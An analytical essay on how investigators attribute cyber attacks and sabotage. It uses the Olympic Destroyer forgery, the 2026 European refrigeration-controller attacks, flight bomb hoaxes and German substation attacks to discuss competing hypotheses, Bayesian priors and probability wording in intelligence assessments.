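In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, rather than a technical puzzle that is either solved or not. They divide the work into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts work out how an attack happened. At the operational level, they ask what the attack was, including the attacker's capabilities, the preparation it needed and the wider activity it belonged to. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why.

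In the invented week, the tactical question about the power failure is how the intruders got into the grid's control system. The operational question is whether the same intruders had practised on other grids or had anything to do with the cable. The strategic question is which government, if any, gave the order. Telling a common planner from an imitator depends mostly on the operational question, and good technical work on one incident isn't enough to answer it. The Fitburg verdict, for example, left open whether anyone ashore gave an order.

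Rid and Buchanan also argue that attribution "is what states make of it", because governments put more people and time into a case when more is at stake politically. This biases the investigation of a cluster of incidents, since investigators are more likely to identify who caused the incidents that embarrassed a government than the minor ones, even if the same people were behind both.

### Keeping intrusions in unnamed groups

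Security companies try not to merge incidents too early. Mandiant, an American company owned by Google, labels each group of unexplained activity "UNC", for "uncategorized", followed by a number. Analysts then record the servers, files and methods that belong to the group. They merge two groups only if both turn out to share something that few others could have, and only later, if at all, do they assign the result to a named actor.

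Tying incidents to one actor can be slow. In December 2020, Mandiant disclosed intrusions that had spread through software from the company SolarWinds, and it labeled the group behind them UNC2452. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. Mandiant did not merge UNC2452 into APT29, its name for that service's hackers, until April 2022.

Waiting to merge groups is worthwhile because one wrong merger leads to further errors. Suppose an analyst merges groups A and B because both used the same free scanning program. If the analyst has already linked A to a country, every later intrusion from one of B's servers will count as evidence against that country. Merging groups in pairs can also put unrelated groups together. If A resembles B in its tools and B resembles C in its choice of targets, an analyst who merges both pairs puts A and C in one group although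 they have nothing in common.

### A forged fingerprint

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down the Games' Wi-Fi and website and left some spectators unable to print tickets. Researchers called it Olympic Destroyer. Within days, security companies noticed that it resembled North Korean, Chinese and Russian hacking tools.

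The best match was with Lazarus, a North Korean group. Programs built with Microsoft's tools usually contain a hidden block of data, the Rich header, which records the versions of those tools. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in an older Lazarus program. Because few people look at this header, the exact match seemed almost enough to identify the attacker.

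Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the program it was attached to (*The devil's in the Rich header*, 2018). The header indicated that the program was built with a version of Microsoft's tools from the late 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program into this one.

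Discovering the forgery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not show who had carried out the attack. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of the 2018 Olympics Cyberattack* (2019) describes how Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, set the malware aside and started from a booby-trapped Word document sent to people connected with the Games. He found other documents made in the same way and followed the servers they contacted. One web address in that network had appeared in an FBI alert about attempts to hack American state election boards in 2016. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks, alleging that they had deliberately imitated Lazarus.

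The forgers could change the header in minutes and could expect malware analysts to find it, but they could not change the record of which servers they had used two years earlier. Investigators can therefore ask of any convenient clue how hard it would have been to plant and whether a forger would have expected them to see it. Contradictions also help, because a forger has to make every detail fit and usually attends to only a few.

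### The October refrigeration attack

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, somebody changed the defrosting settings on refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France, most of them supermarkets. Freezers heated up, stock spoiled, and at least 15 fires started. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), an analysis by the internet security company DomainTools, describes a shop in Gradignan where the defrost cycle ran for eight hours and the temperature reached about 50°C.

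On 9 November France blamed Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps for the attack. The evidence is in CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026, CERTFR-2026-CTI-009), a report from a coordination centre that includes the national cybersecurity agency, the military's cyber command and the foreign and domestic intelligence services. These agencies name the Guards as the sponsor and one of their cyber units, Shahid Kaveh, as the perpetrator. They rely on what French lawyers call a *faisceau d'indices*, a bundle of indications, and list four.

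Shared infrastructure is the first and strongest kind of evidence. In the same period, the attackers' infrastructure was also used to scan Schneider Electric controllers of a type common in small power and water plants. This is good evidence that one group did both. It also fits with the tampering at several small French hydroelectric plants at the time of the refrigeration attack. The agencies treat that tampering as part of the same operation. The link from the scanning to Shahid Kaveh is weaker. It rests on the use of the Modbus protocol on port 502 to contact controllers, a technique the unit has used since at least April 2026. Modbus is a public industrial standard and 502 is its standard port, so most people who scan such equipment would do the same. Servers that the unit had already used in April would have been much better evidence, but the agencies mention none.

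The second indication is that the attackers used FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices, which the unit regularly uses. But anyone can use FOFA. If, hypothetically, 100 groups could have carried out the attack and 60 of them use FOFA, this evidence would rule out 40 groups and leave 60.

The third is that CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet linked to the unit, publicised the attack on 13 October. By then the sabotage was a day old and hundreds of shops knew about it, so the outlet could have learned of it from the news. Shahid Kaveh publicly claims some of its attacks under the names of invented activist groups, such as CyberAveng3rs, but the French list includes no such claim for this one. The CyberbanNews item would be stronger evidence if it had contained unpublished details, but the agencies cite none.

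The last is that investigators found traces of Farsi in the attack infrastructure. Either the attackers write Farsi or they wanted to look as if they did, and after Olympic Destroyer, investigators need a reason to dismiss the second possibility. The agencies don't say where the traces were. A note on a server that the attackers never expected anyone to seize would be more convincing than a word left in a file on a victim's machine.

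The unit's record adds some evidence. It claimed a sabotage campaign that hit refrigeration equipment in Israel in March and April 2026, and it has had scripts for taking control of Schneider, Siemens and Rockwell devices since at least June 2024. Few groups have attacked refrigeration on a large scale, but others targeted it before this unit did. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Danish manufacturer Danfoss told customers in 2025 that attackers had used its controllers to hit Russian supermarkets at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, and another 40 shops in Israel.

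All four indications concern who carried out the attack. None is direct evidence of an order or a payment, so the claim that the Guards sponsored it depends on the unit belonging to them. Inferring sponsorship from that is reasonable for a military unit, but it leaves open how high up the decision was made.

Other investigators reached the same view. Reuters' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026) cites three people who said that Microsoft had privately tied the October sabotage to Iran at least two weeks earlier. The Pentagon also considers Iran a suspect in refrigerator failures at six or more US military shops in August. Outsiders cannot tell whether these opinions rest on separate evidence or on the same servers. Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026) reports that Paris prosecutors have requested international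 arrest warrants for the unit's head, two deputies and other suspects. A government that names and pictures individuals probably has more evidence than it has published, but that is a guess about how governments behave. DomainTools points out that no independent party has verified the French evidence.

The same French report has a better-documented case. In July 2024 another unit of the Guards, Shahid Shoostari, broke into a company that ran video screens for the Paris Olympics and tried, but failed, to display photomontages attacking Israeli athletes. Investigators saw two addresses belonging to Iranian internet providers in use on the company's network. They also found that the photomontages had first appeared on a Persian-language Instagram account on 24 July, the day before the intrusion came to light. Whoever ran the account may have got the pictures from the attackers, or the attackers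 may have taken them from Instagram, so the pictures alone do not establish authorship. But a copycat could not have learned of the plan from the news, which had not yet reported it.

### The second wave

In the early hours of Monday 2 November, freezers overheated again, this time in several countries at once. The first reports covered more than 50 shops in Belgium, a few in Sweden and over a dozen elsewhere. In all, the overheating affected more than 100 establishments in at least 11 countries, including three sites of France's national blood service, where independent monitoring saved the stored products.

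The French report of 9 November does not cover this wave, so the accusation against Shahid Kaveh applies only to the October attack. The similarities between the two attacks are not enough to extend it. Both hit similar controllers, pushed freezers to about 50°C and came in the night between a Sunday and a Monday. But the press had been describing the October method for three weeks, so another actor could have copied it, and a Sunday night suits any saboteur who wants the shops empty. In Mandiant's terms, the November wave should keep its own label until somebody finds a link that few other actors could share, such as a server used in both attacks.

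The method was also trivial, according to DomainTools, because many of the controllers were reachable from the internet and still had their default passwords, and the intruders only had to give them ordinary commands. Okunytė (2026) reported in *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems* that 13,000 European systems were still vulnerable after the attacks. More people can imitate an easy attack, so a matching method is weaker evidence that one actor was responsible.

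Evidence of preparation could help distinguish a planner from an imitator. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe's fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reported that someone had tested these systems in advance. If the same party probed Belgian and Swedish controllers before 12 October, it cannot have got the idea from the French attack. Probing after that date would fit either an imitator or a planner. Even early probing needs careful interpretation, because researchers and criminals constantly scan the whole internet.

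According to DomainTools, Romania's national cybersecurity director thought the incidents were technically unsophisticated and did not suspect a state. The lack of sophistication is hard to dispute, but it is little reason to rule out a state, because a government that wants to ruin frozen food has no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works. Saher Naumaan of the security company Proofpoint told Reuters that the sabotage was less a measure of Iran's skill than of "how exposed these systems are". When an attack is easy, more actors could have carried it out, including states.

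Two pro-Russian hacker groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, did claim the attacks. Shakirov (2026), in *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, reconstructed how the claim came about, in Moscow time:

1. At 11:00 on 3 November Cyber Pulse, a Telegram channel about information security, wrote that the attacks resembled earlier work by Z-Pentest.
2. At 14:47 NoName057(16) claimed to have flooded Danfoss's website with traffic, and published what it presented as clients' and employees' passwords.
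3. At 19:40 it posted an AI-generated video in which it and Z-Pentest took credit for the refrigeration attacks, naming the two makes of equipment that Cyber Pulse had named.
4. At 11:31 the next day it reposted the Cyber Pulse item.

The video contained no evidence. Ticinonews' *«Due gruppi di hacker filorussi rivendicano gli attacchi ai supermercati»* (2026) quotes the two pro-Russian groups claiming the supermarket attacks as stressing that they needed no malware and simply used the systems' built-in functions, which was already public knowledge. Shakirov adds that both groups normally claim attacks immediately, but this claim came three weeks after the first wave, and that their earlier attacks on industrial devices were mostly one-offs. He does not rule the groups out. DomainTools is somewhat less skeptical and considers the claim consistent with their methods and history.

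Based on Shakirov's timeline, the groups most likely claimed responsibility opportunistically, for the publicity. The episode also shows how a guess can come to look like evidence. A channel suggests who was responsible, the group it names agrees, and a newspaper reader who sees only the group's claim believes that somebody has confessed.

When DomainTools published its analysis on 13 November, no public finding had tied the November wave to anyone. A spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity centre had warned on the first day that it might never be possible to identify the attackers. On 22 November, Euronews' *Hot freezers, lost GPS and fake bombs* (2026) reported that only three of the incidents on a list kept by Europe's main technology industry group had a known culprit.

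### The flight hoaxes

On 3 November, the day after the second wave, hoax bomb threats hit at least seven flights and a cruise ship. By the end of 5 November they had affected nearly 30 more flights, according to The Straits Times' *New wave of bomb hoaxes hits dozens of flights across Europe* (2026). Fighter jets escorted some of the aircraft, but nobody found a bomb.

CBS News' *As 18 European flights get bomb threats in a day* (2026) quotes an expert who inferred from so many hoaxes in so short a time that this was "a very deliberate act". But every bomb hoax is deliberate, and the number of flights threatened is a poor guide to how many people sent the threats. Spanish police received three emails within 20 minutes that together named six flights, and the email to Rome's airports named two. As with cables and anchors, it is better to count acts, which here are emails, but one person can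 write many emails in an afternoon.

The Rome email was signed by "fighters of the Male State", an anti-feminist movement that the Russian blogger Vladislav Pozdnyakov founded in 2016. A Russian court banned it as extremist in 2021 (Cook, 2026, *Who are fighters of the Male State?*). Pozdnyakov said that the group no longer existed and that whoever was using its name was "essentially flying someone else's flag". Neither the signature nor his denial is worth much as evidence by itself, because anybody can type a signature and he would probably deny involvement whether or not the group was responsible.

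The senders' addresses are also weak evidence. By 12 November similar threats had reached thousands of Italian schools, and *Allarmi bomba, email partite da 4 Paesi* (Musacchio, 2026) traced two of the mailboxes. One belonged to a former student of Dayeh University in Taiwan, whose account somebody had apparently taken over, and the other to a secondary school in Melbourne. Musacchio adds that the origin of a mailbox does not identify the person using it. But if investigators found that one computer had logged in to both accounts, they could still treat the two sets of threats as one without knowing whose computer it was.

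There is some evidence that a few of the threats are connected. ABC News' *What to know about the hoax bomb threats that targeted flights* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a second European airport that received a message worded like the Rome email. If it arrived before the press quoted that email, the similarity suggests one sender or a shared template. If it arrived afterwards, a copycat could have written it. The same report mentions a man whom Dutch military police detained at Schiphol over a threat to a Prague flight and released the next day, with no known connection to the other threats. Matthew Borie, of the aviation security company Osprey Flight Solutions, said the possibilities included copycats following a single threat, one person or group behind many threats, and operations by a state or its supporters. He saw possible Russian involvement and added that Iran was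 just as active in parts of Europe.

The public evidence linking the hoaxes to the refrigerator hacks consists of timing, location and a general resemblance, since both were cheap and caused alarm across several countries. Italian prosecutors in Rome, Milan and Busto Arsizio opened inquiries against persons unknown. The headline of Zazoom's *Allarmi bomba sugli aerei coinvolti più scali* (2026), an item on a news aggregator, mentions "possible links" with the refrigerator hackers, which is a lead at best. No public report describes a shared server, mailbox, payment or suspect, and the Associated Press found no evidence connecting the hoaxes to any government.

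The timing is weak evidence of a link. Refrigerators had been in the news for three weeks before the first hoax, so almost any disturbance in Europe that month would have seemed to follow from that news. In the same week, thieves stole more than $112 million from a French bank, and the Italian foreign minister's personal data was leaked, which Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni blamed on pro-Russian hackers. An analyst who groups all of these incidents only because they happened in the same week has skipped the operational level.

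The refrigeration attacks may well have influenced the hoaxers, who could reasonably have expected a bomb threat to get attention after seeing people across a continent worry about their freezers. That would be imitation or opportunism, and arresting the refrigeration attackers would not have stopped it. To show a common planner, investigators would need evidence such as a message from before 2 November that mentions both the attacks and the hoaxes, or a mailbox used for the hoaxes that somebody had logged into from the refrigeration attackers' servers.

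### The Carfil fire

Investigators tied a September 2026 fire at Carfil, a Romanian arms manufacturer, to a network with suspects in custody in Germany and Poland. The suspects give investigators sources of evidence that the refrigerator and hoax cases lack so far. A person in custody has a telephone, a bank account, a travel history and perhaps an accomplice who is willing to talk, and investigators can check each of these against the others. A forger would find it very hard to plant consistent evidence of all these kinds in two countries.

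Such a network is also direct evidence that incidents are linked. If the suspects in Germany and Poland answered to the same handler or drew on the same money, police can check whether that handler or money was involved in other fires. They can do so before deciding which government, if any, was behind the network.

Suspects may still know very little about their employer. Recruits hired through a messaging app may have only a nickname and a cryptocurrency payment to describe, and their handler may work for more than one client. A suspect hoping for a shorter sentence also has a reason to name whichever state the police seem to have in mind. Even a solid Carfil case would not help explain the refrigerators or the hoaxes unless one of the network's members, accounts or payments were also linked to those incidents.

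## Weighing the explanations and stating confidence

In most cases the evidence leaves more than one explanation possible, so analysts have to judge how likely each one is. The best-known method is *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He meant it to counter *confirmation bias*, the habit of favouring one explanation early and then noticing mainly the evidence that supports it.

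### Heuer's eight steps

1. List all the reasonable explanations, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, asking whether that item is consistent with each explanation.
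4. Refine the matrix by rewording or adding explanations and deleting evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the explanation. The most probable one is usually the one with the least evidence against it, not the most for it.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the favourite.
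8. State in advance which future events would change the judgement.

The fourth step depends on what Heuer calls *diagnosticity*. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it hardly helps identify the illness, because many illnesses cause a fever. Statisticians measure the same thing with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for choosing between them.

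### Two German substations

On the morning of 1 September 2026, explosive devices caused short circuits at a substation near the Jänschwalde coal-fired power station in north-eastern Germany. That evening a short circuit at the Bergheim substation near Cologne, on the other side of the country, took five coal-fired units offline. Neither incident caused a general power cut. ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026) quotes police as treating the Bergheim failure as a crime, not a technical defect.

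On the same day, the German government blamed Russia for an attempted attack on Leipzig/Halle Airport in August with a drone carrying explosives. Jan Redmann, the interior minister of Brandenburg, where Jänschwalde lies, called the situation a "hybrid threat" and said officials could not rule out foreign powers. By the next evening, officials had mentioned two kinds of suspect, a foreign power and left-wing extremists, according to AP's *Germany probes suspected sabotage after disruption at 2 power substations* (2026). They had not said whether the incidents were connected. Schmalenberg (2026), in the Cologne newspaper report *Sabotageangriff in Bergheim*, considered the same two possibilities.

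The matrix below uses only what the press had reported by then. It adds two explanations that officials had not named: a single person and two separate attackers. The ratings are illustrative, and another analyst might change several of them.

| Reported by 2 September | Foreign state | Extremist group | One person | Two separate attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive devices at Jänschwalde | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
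| Short circuit at Bergheim the same day, across the country | Fits | Fits | Weakly against | Against |
| Both substations served coal-fired plants | Fits | Fits | Fits | Weakly against |
| No claim of responsibility in the first reports | Fits | Weakly against | Weakly against | Weakly against |
| Government accuses Russia over Leipzig | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Heuer would delete the first and last rows because they fit every explanation. In the remaining rows, only the foreign-state explanation has no evidence against it, so an analyst who followed the fifth step mechanically would have ranked it first.

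That answer now looks wrong, for two general reasons. A capable, secretive state could do almost anything, so hardly any evidence counts against the theory that one was responsible. The same is true of any hidden planner whose aims the analyst leaves vague. The word "fits" also doesn't show how well each explanation fits. An opponent of coal would nearly always attack substations that serve coal plants, whereas a state might well attack them but could just as easily choose others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of both sites serving coal plants is 0.2 if a state was responsible and 0.9 if an opponent of coal was. The row then favours the opponent of coal by 4.5 to 1, even though both cells contain the word "fits".

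A few days later, on 3 September, a passer-by found a suspicious device near a substation in Dormagen, outside Düsseldorf. Investigators had also received a letter claiming responsibility for several of the attacks as part of a fight against fossil fuels, and they were looking for its suspected author, a man from Gevelsberg. The Insider's *Germany investigates new attempted sabotage at power substation* (2026) reports that on 4 September police were still checking whether the letters were authentic and connected.

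The letter mentioned a substation at Weisweiler, near Aachen. On 7 September police found launch devices on a high-voltage line near the Weisweiler power station, and the next day they arrested the 48-year-old nearby with explosives in his possession, according to ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). German media reported that investigators had also found traces of explosives in his flat (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026).

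The letters carried more weight than an ordinary claim of responsibility because, according to the federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, they contained knowledge that only the perpetrator could have had. Investigators allege that the suspect used homemade rockets, including more than 20 at Jänschwalde, to shoot thin conductive wire across the lines (Connor, 2026, *Germany*).

Searchers in Saxony found twelve more homemade devices on 4 September. Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Dresden's *Angriffe auf elektrische Infrastruktur in Sachsen* (2026), a statement by the state's chief prosecutors, gives two reasons for examining a link with the other states' cases. The letter mentioned one of the crime scenes, and the devices were of a similar type.

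Dobrindt attributed the attacks to a lone offender and called them "climate terrorism". dpa-AFX's *Stromnetz-Angriff* (2026) reports that a court remanded the suspect in custody on 9 September. Federal prosecutors took over the case a day later because of its scale. The headline of dpa's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026) raised the possibility of more than 160 targets. In October a judge at the Federal Court of Justice put an arrest warrant into effect, according to dpa-AFX's *Sabotage am Stromnetz* (2026). None of these steps is a verdict, and the claim that he acted alone rests mainly on officials' statements.

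If the officials are right, one man, not a state, planned both substation incidents. An analyst who had blamed Russia for the drone and both substations would have been wrong about two of the three incidents. Redmann's remark was literally true, but "cannot rule out" is compatible with a probability of 1% or of 60%, so it gave the public very little information.

### Experiments on whether the method helps

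In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues asked 24 people to investigate an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants without professional analysis experience.

In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty working analysts either to use ACH or to work as they liked on a problem with correct probabilities that could be calculated. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the researchers thought it might increase inconsistency and error.

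*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined how accurate the answers were. Analysts judged which of several fictional tribes a person belonged to, given how common various traits were in each tribe. The ACH group was better at recognising useful information, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate. Both papers appear to describe the same fifty analysts, so they probably report the same test.

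Two other studies found similar results. Whitesmith's *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2019) found that ACH made no difference to how many people showed confirmation bias or were swayed by the order of the evidence. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin's *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020) compared ACH with a step-by-step use of Bayes's theorem. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with overlapping evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent.

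A simple arithmetic correction did much better. Many analysts gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. An agency could do this without training anyone, provided its analysts write down their probabilities before they confer.

Defenders of ACH can reply that these experiments test the wrong thing. Heuer wrote that the method guarantees "an appropriate process of analysis" and leaves a record that others can check, but he never promised correct answers. In the tribe problem, the researchers supplied reliable evidence and a complete list of explanations, whereas real analysts have to think of the explanations themselves and decide which reports to trust. Participants in these tests also didn't need to show a sceptical colleague how they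 had reached a conclusion. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, another former CIA officer, recommend the method largely for groups, because colleagues can use the matrix to see exactly where they disagree.

The German case partly supports this reply. Writing out the columns would have prompted somebody to ask why officials had mentioned states and extremists but not one angry man with a truck. But the claimed benefits are mostly untested, and if the method does not improve accuracy on a well-defined problem, its defenders need evidence that it does on a messy one. It is safest to use only the first four steps, to collect explanations and discard useless evidence, and counting the marks in each column adds little.

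### Putting numbers on the explanations

Bayes's theorem replaces "fits" and "against" with probabilities. An analyst starts with a *prior*, the probability of each explanation before considering the evidence, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, and divides by the total for all the explanations:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all explanations]

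Here H is an explanation and E is the evidence. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, several incidents in different countries share a method, and investigators later find the same technical trace at each.

| | Common planner | Imitation or shared conditions | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Probability of the same method | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| After the method | 17% | 68% | 15% |
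| Probability of the shared trace | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After the trace | 89% | 9% | 2% |

For the matching method, the products are 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 for a planner, 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 for imitation and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for unconnected incidents. Dividing each by their sum, 0.205, gives 17%, 68% and 15%. The matching method makes a planner more than three times as likely as before, but its main effect is to reduce the probability that the incidents are unconnected from 60% to 15%. Imitation is still much more likely than a planner because imitators copy methods.

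The trace reverses the ranking of the explanations. It is 40 times as probable under a planner as under imitation, which raises the probability of a planner to 89%. This calculation assumes that the trace is independent of the shared method. If the attackers share a method only because they share a program, the two are partly the same evidence, and multiplying their likelihood ratios overstates the case for a planner.

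The result also depends on how easily somebody else could have produced the trace. The makers of Olympic Destroyer copied a hidden data block from a North Korean program, so analysts should not assume that forgery is rare. If an imitator could plant the trace with probability 0.05 instead of 0.01, the likelihood ratio between planner and imitation falls from 40 to 8. The probabilities are then about 66% for a planner, 33% for imitation, and 1% for unconnected incidents. This change of four percentage points triples the chance of blaming a planner who does not exist, from 11% to 34%.

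Suppose next that a militant group claims the incidents, and that it would have done so with probability 0.3 whichever explanation is true, because it claims whatever makes the news. Multiplying all three products by 0.3 leaves their proportions unchanged, so the probability of a planner stays at 66%, even if the group repeats the claim. A vague warning from a service that issues such warnings every month also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

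Counting a source twice does more harm. If two agencies report the planted-or-genuine trace and an analyst treats their reports as independent when both came from the same security company, the ratio of 8 enters the calculation twice. The probability of a planner then rises from 66% to 94% without any new evidence. Analysts can avoid this by tracing each report back to whoever first observed the fact. Outsiders often cannot do so, as with Microsoft's reported agreement with the French attribution of the October refrigeration attack to Iran.

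### Where priors come from

The 5% prior for the planner in the example affects the result as much as the trace does. If the evidence stays the same, including the 0.05 for a planted trace, and the other two priors are kept in proportion, a 1% prior for the planner gives a final probability of 27%, and a 20% prior gives 90%. Two analysts with different priors can therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still reach opposite conclusions.

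Leaving out the prior does not solve the problem. ACH has no row for it, which in effect treats the explanations as equally likely at the start. In this example, equal priors would put the probability of a planner at 93%.

A prior should come from the record of similar cases. If an agency had examined 60 earlier clusters and found a common planner behind three, 5% would be a reasonable starting point (these numbers too are invented). But gaps in such records can bias the prior in either direction. Clusters whose planner was never caught are recorded as coincidences, which makes the prior too low. Clusters that nobody investigated, because nobody suspected a plan, are missing, which makes the prior too high. A record from before 2022 may also be a poor guide to Russia's behaviour during the war in Ukraine.

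Analysts also disagree about which cases are similar. Comparing the substations with attacks on Germany's grid favours domestic extremists. In a question to the government (Bundestag, 2026), members of parliament wrote that a left-wing extremist "Vulkangruppe" had claimed the January 2026 arson on cables at Berlin's Lichterfelde power station, in a letter that Berlin police considered authentic. Comparing the substations with suspected Russian sabotage, including the Leipzig drone, favours a foreign state instead. Both comparisons are defensible.

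Precedent can mislead in either direction. In July 2026 Jost Maurin argued in the Berlin newspaper taz that people who hastily blame left-wing extremists for attacks on railways and the grid confuse suspicion with proof, which is dangerous at a time of hybrid attacks. Precedent can justify starting with a higher prior, but it is not evidence about the new case. It is a mistake to count it twice, first in the prior and then as evidence against the same suspect.

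Specialists' priors may also reflect their jobs, since an officer who has spent ten years on Russian sabotage knows many cases in which Russia was guilty and few warehouse fires caused by bad wiring. Agencies can limit this by writing the prior down before the evidence arrives and asking people from other desks for theirs. If the dispute persists, reporting the range is more honest than reporting a single figure. A minister who reads "between 27% and 90%, depending on how common such plans are" can see that more forensic work on the same trace may not settle the matter.

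### Probability words

Agencies usually state their confidence in words rather than numbers. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA's Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

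Standard scales are meant to prevent this. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standard for American intelligence agencies, assigns a probability range to each term. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office that sets standards for government analysts, publishes a "probability yardstick".

| US term | US range | British term | British range |
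|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst whose estimate is 37% has to choose a neighbouring term. The scales also differ, which can cause confusion when allies share reports. A "realistic possibility" in a British assessment means slightly less than an even chance, but an American reader might think it means a small chance. On either scale, the 66% estimate for the invented planner counts as "likely". With the lower prior it would be "unlikely", and with the higher one "very likely" or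 "highly likely", depending on the scale.

Readers rarely know the scales. *Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing Than Numbers* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the probability terms in Directive 203 on 924 people. With no guidance, their interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time on average. Printing the numerical range in brackets after each term raised this to 66%, while a link to the table or a pop-up note made little difference.

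Readers also tend to take terms such as "very likely" to mean something closer to 50% than the writer intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found this when they surveyed readers of climate reports in 24 countries for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*. A reader who does the same with an intelligence report will worry too much about a plan that the agency calls very unlikely and too little about one it calls very likely. Putting numbers in the text is an easy remedy, and an agency that fears false precision can give a range.

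### Confidence and dissent

Analysts attach a *confidence level* to a judgement to show how strong its basis is, separately from the probability of the event. Directive 203 bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind an assessment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. High confidence usually means good information from several sources. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful reliability. British analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability yardstick.

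The likelihood of an event and the confidence behind that estimate can vary independently. Someone who has examined a fair coin has high confidence that heads has a 50% chance. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin of Covid-19 more likely than a natural one, with low confidence. A reader who takes "low confidence" to mean "probably not" would wrongly conclude that the CIA favoured a natural origin. Readers can also mistake "high confidence" for "certain", when it could describe a well-supported judgement that something has a roughly even chance.

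Intelligence Community Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence. An assessment of a hypothetical cluster of crises could read: "A common planner is likely (55–80%). Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it depends on one technical trace that an imitator could have planted, and on a disputed estimate of how common such plans are." Analysts should also state what would change their judgement, such as finding an identical trace in a file that predates the first press report. Governments decide separately how probable a plan must be before they act, based on the harm that would follow from acting on a coincidence or ignoring a real plan.

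Agencies often disagree, and compromise wording can hide the disagreement. If one service puts the chance of a planner at 80% and another at 10%, the phrase "possibly coordinated" describes neither view, and a minister cannot tell that one service is fairly sure. In its public white paper of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons, the CIA wrote that most specialists thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. The CIA did not mention that the doubters included the Energy Department, which had the government's leading experts on enrichment.

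The American assessment of January 2017 on Russian interference in the presidential election handled a smaller disagreement better. In it, the CIA and the FBI expressed high confidence that Vladimir Putin's government had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances, while the National Security Agency expressed moderate confidence. In 2025 a CIA review concluded that the judgement had not merited high confidence. Readers in 2017 already had a warning, because the report showed which agency was less sure and about which judgement.

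A useful dissent also gives its reason. Two intelligence services may differ because they start from different priors, because they disagree about how easily somebody could plant a trace, or because one distrusts an informant whom the other has used for years. The first disagreement calls for a better list of past cases, the second for a forensic test, and the third for another look at the informant's record.

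## Historical cases of patterns wrongly seen and plans missed

Archives, trials and memoirs sometimes show, years later, whether a cluster of crises was planned. Within two weeks in the autumn of 1956, governments missed a real plan and suspected others that did not exist.

### Suez and Hungary, 1956

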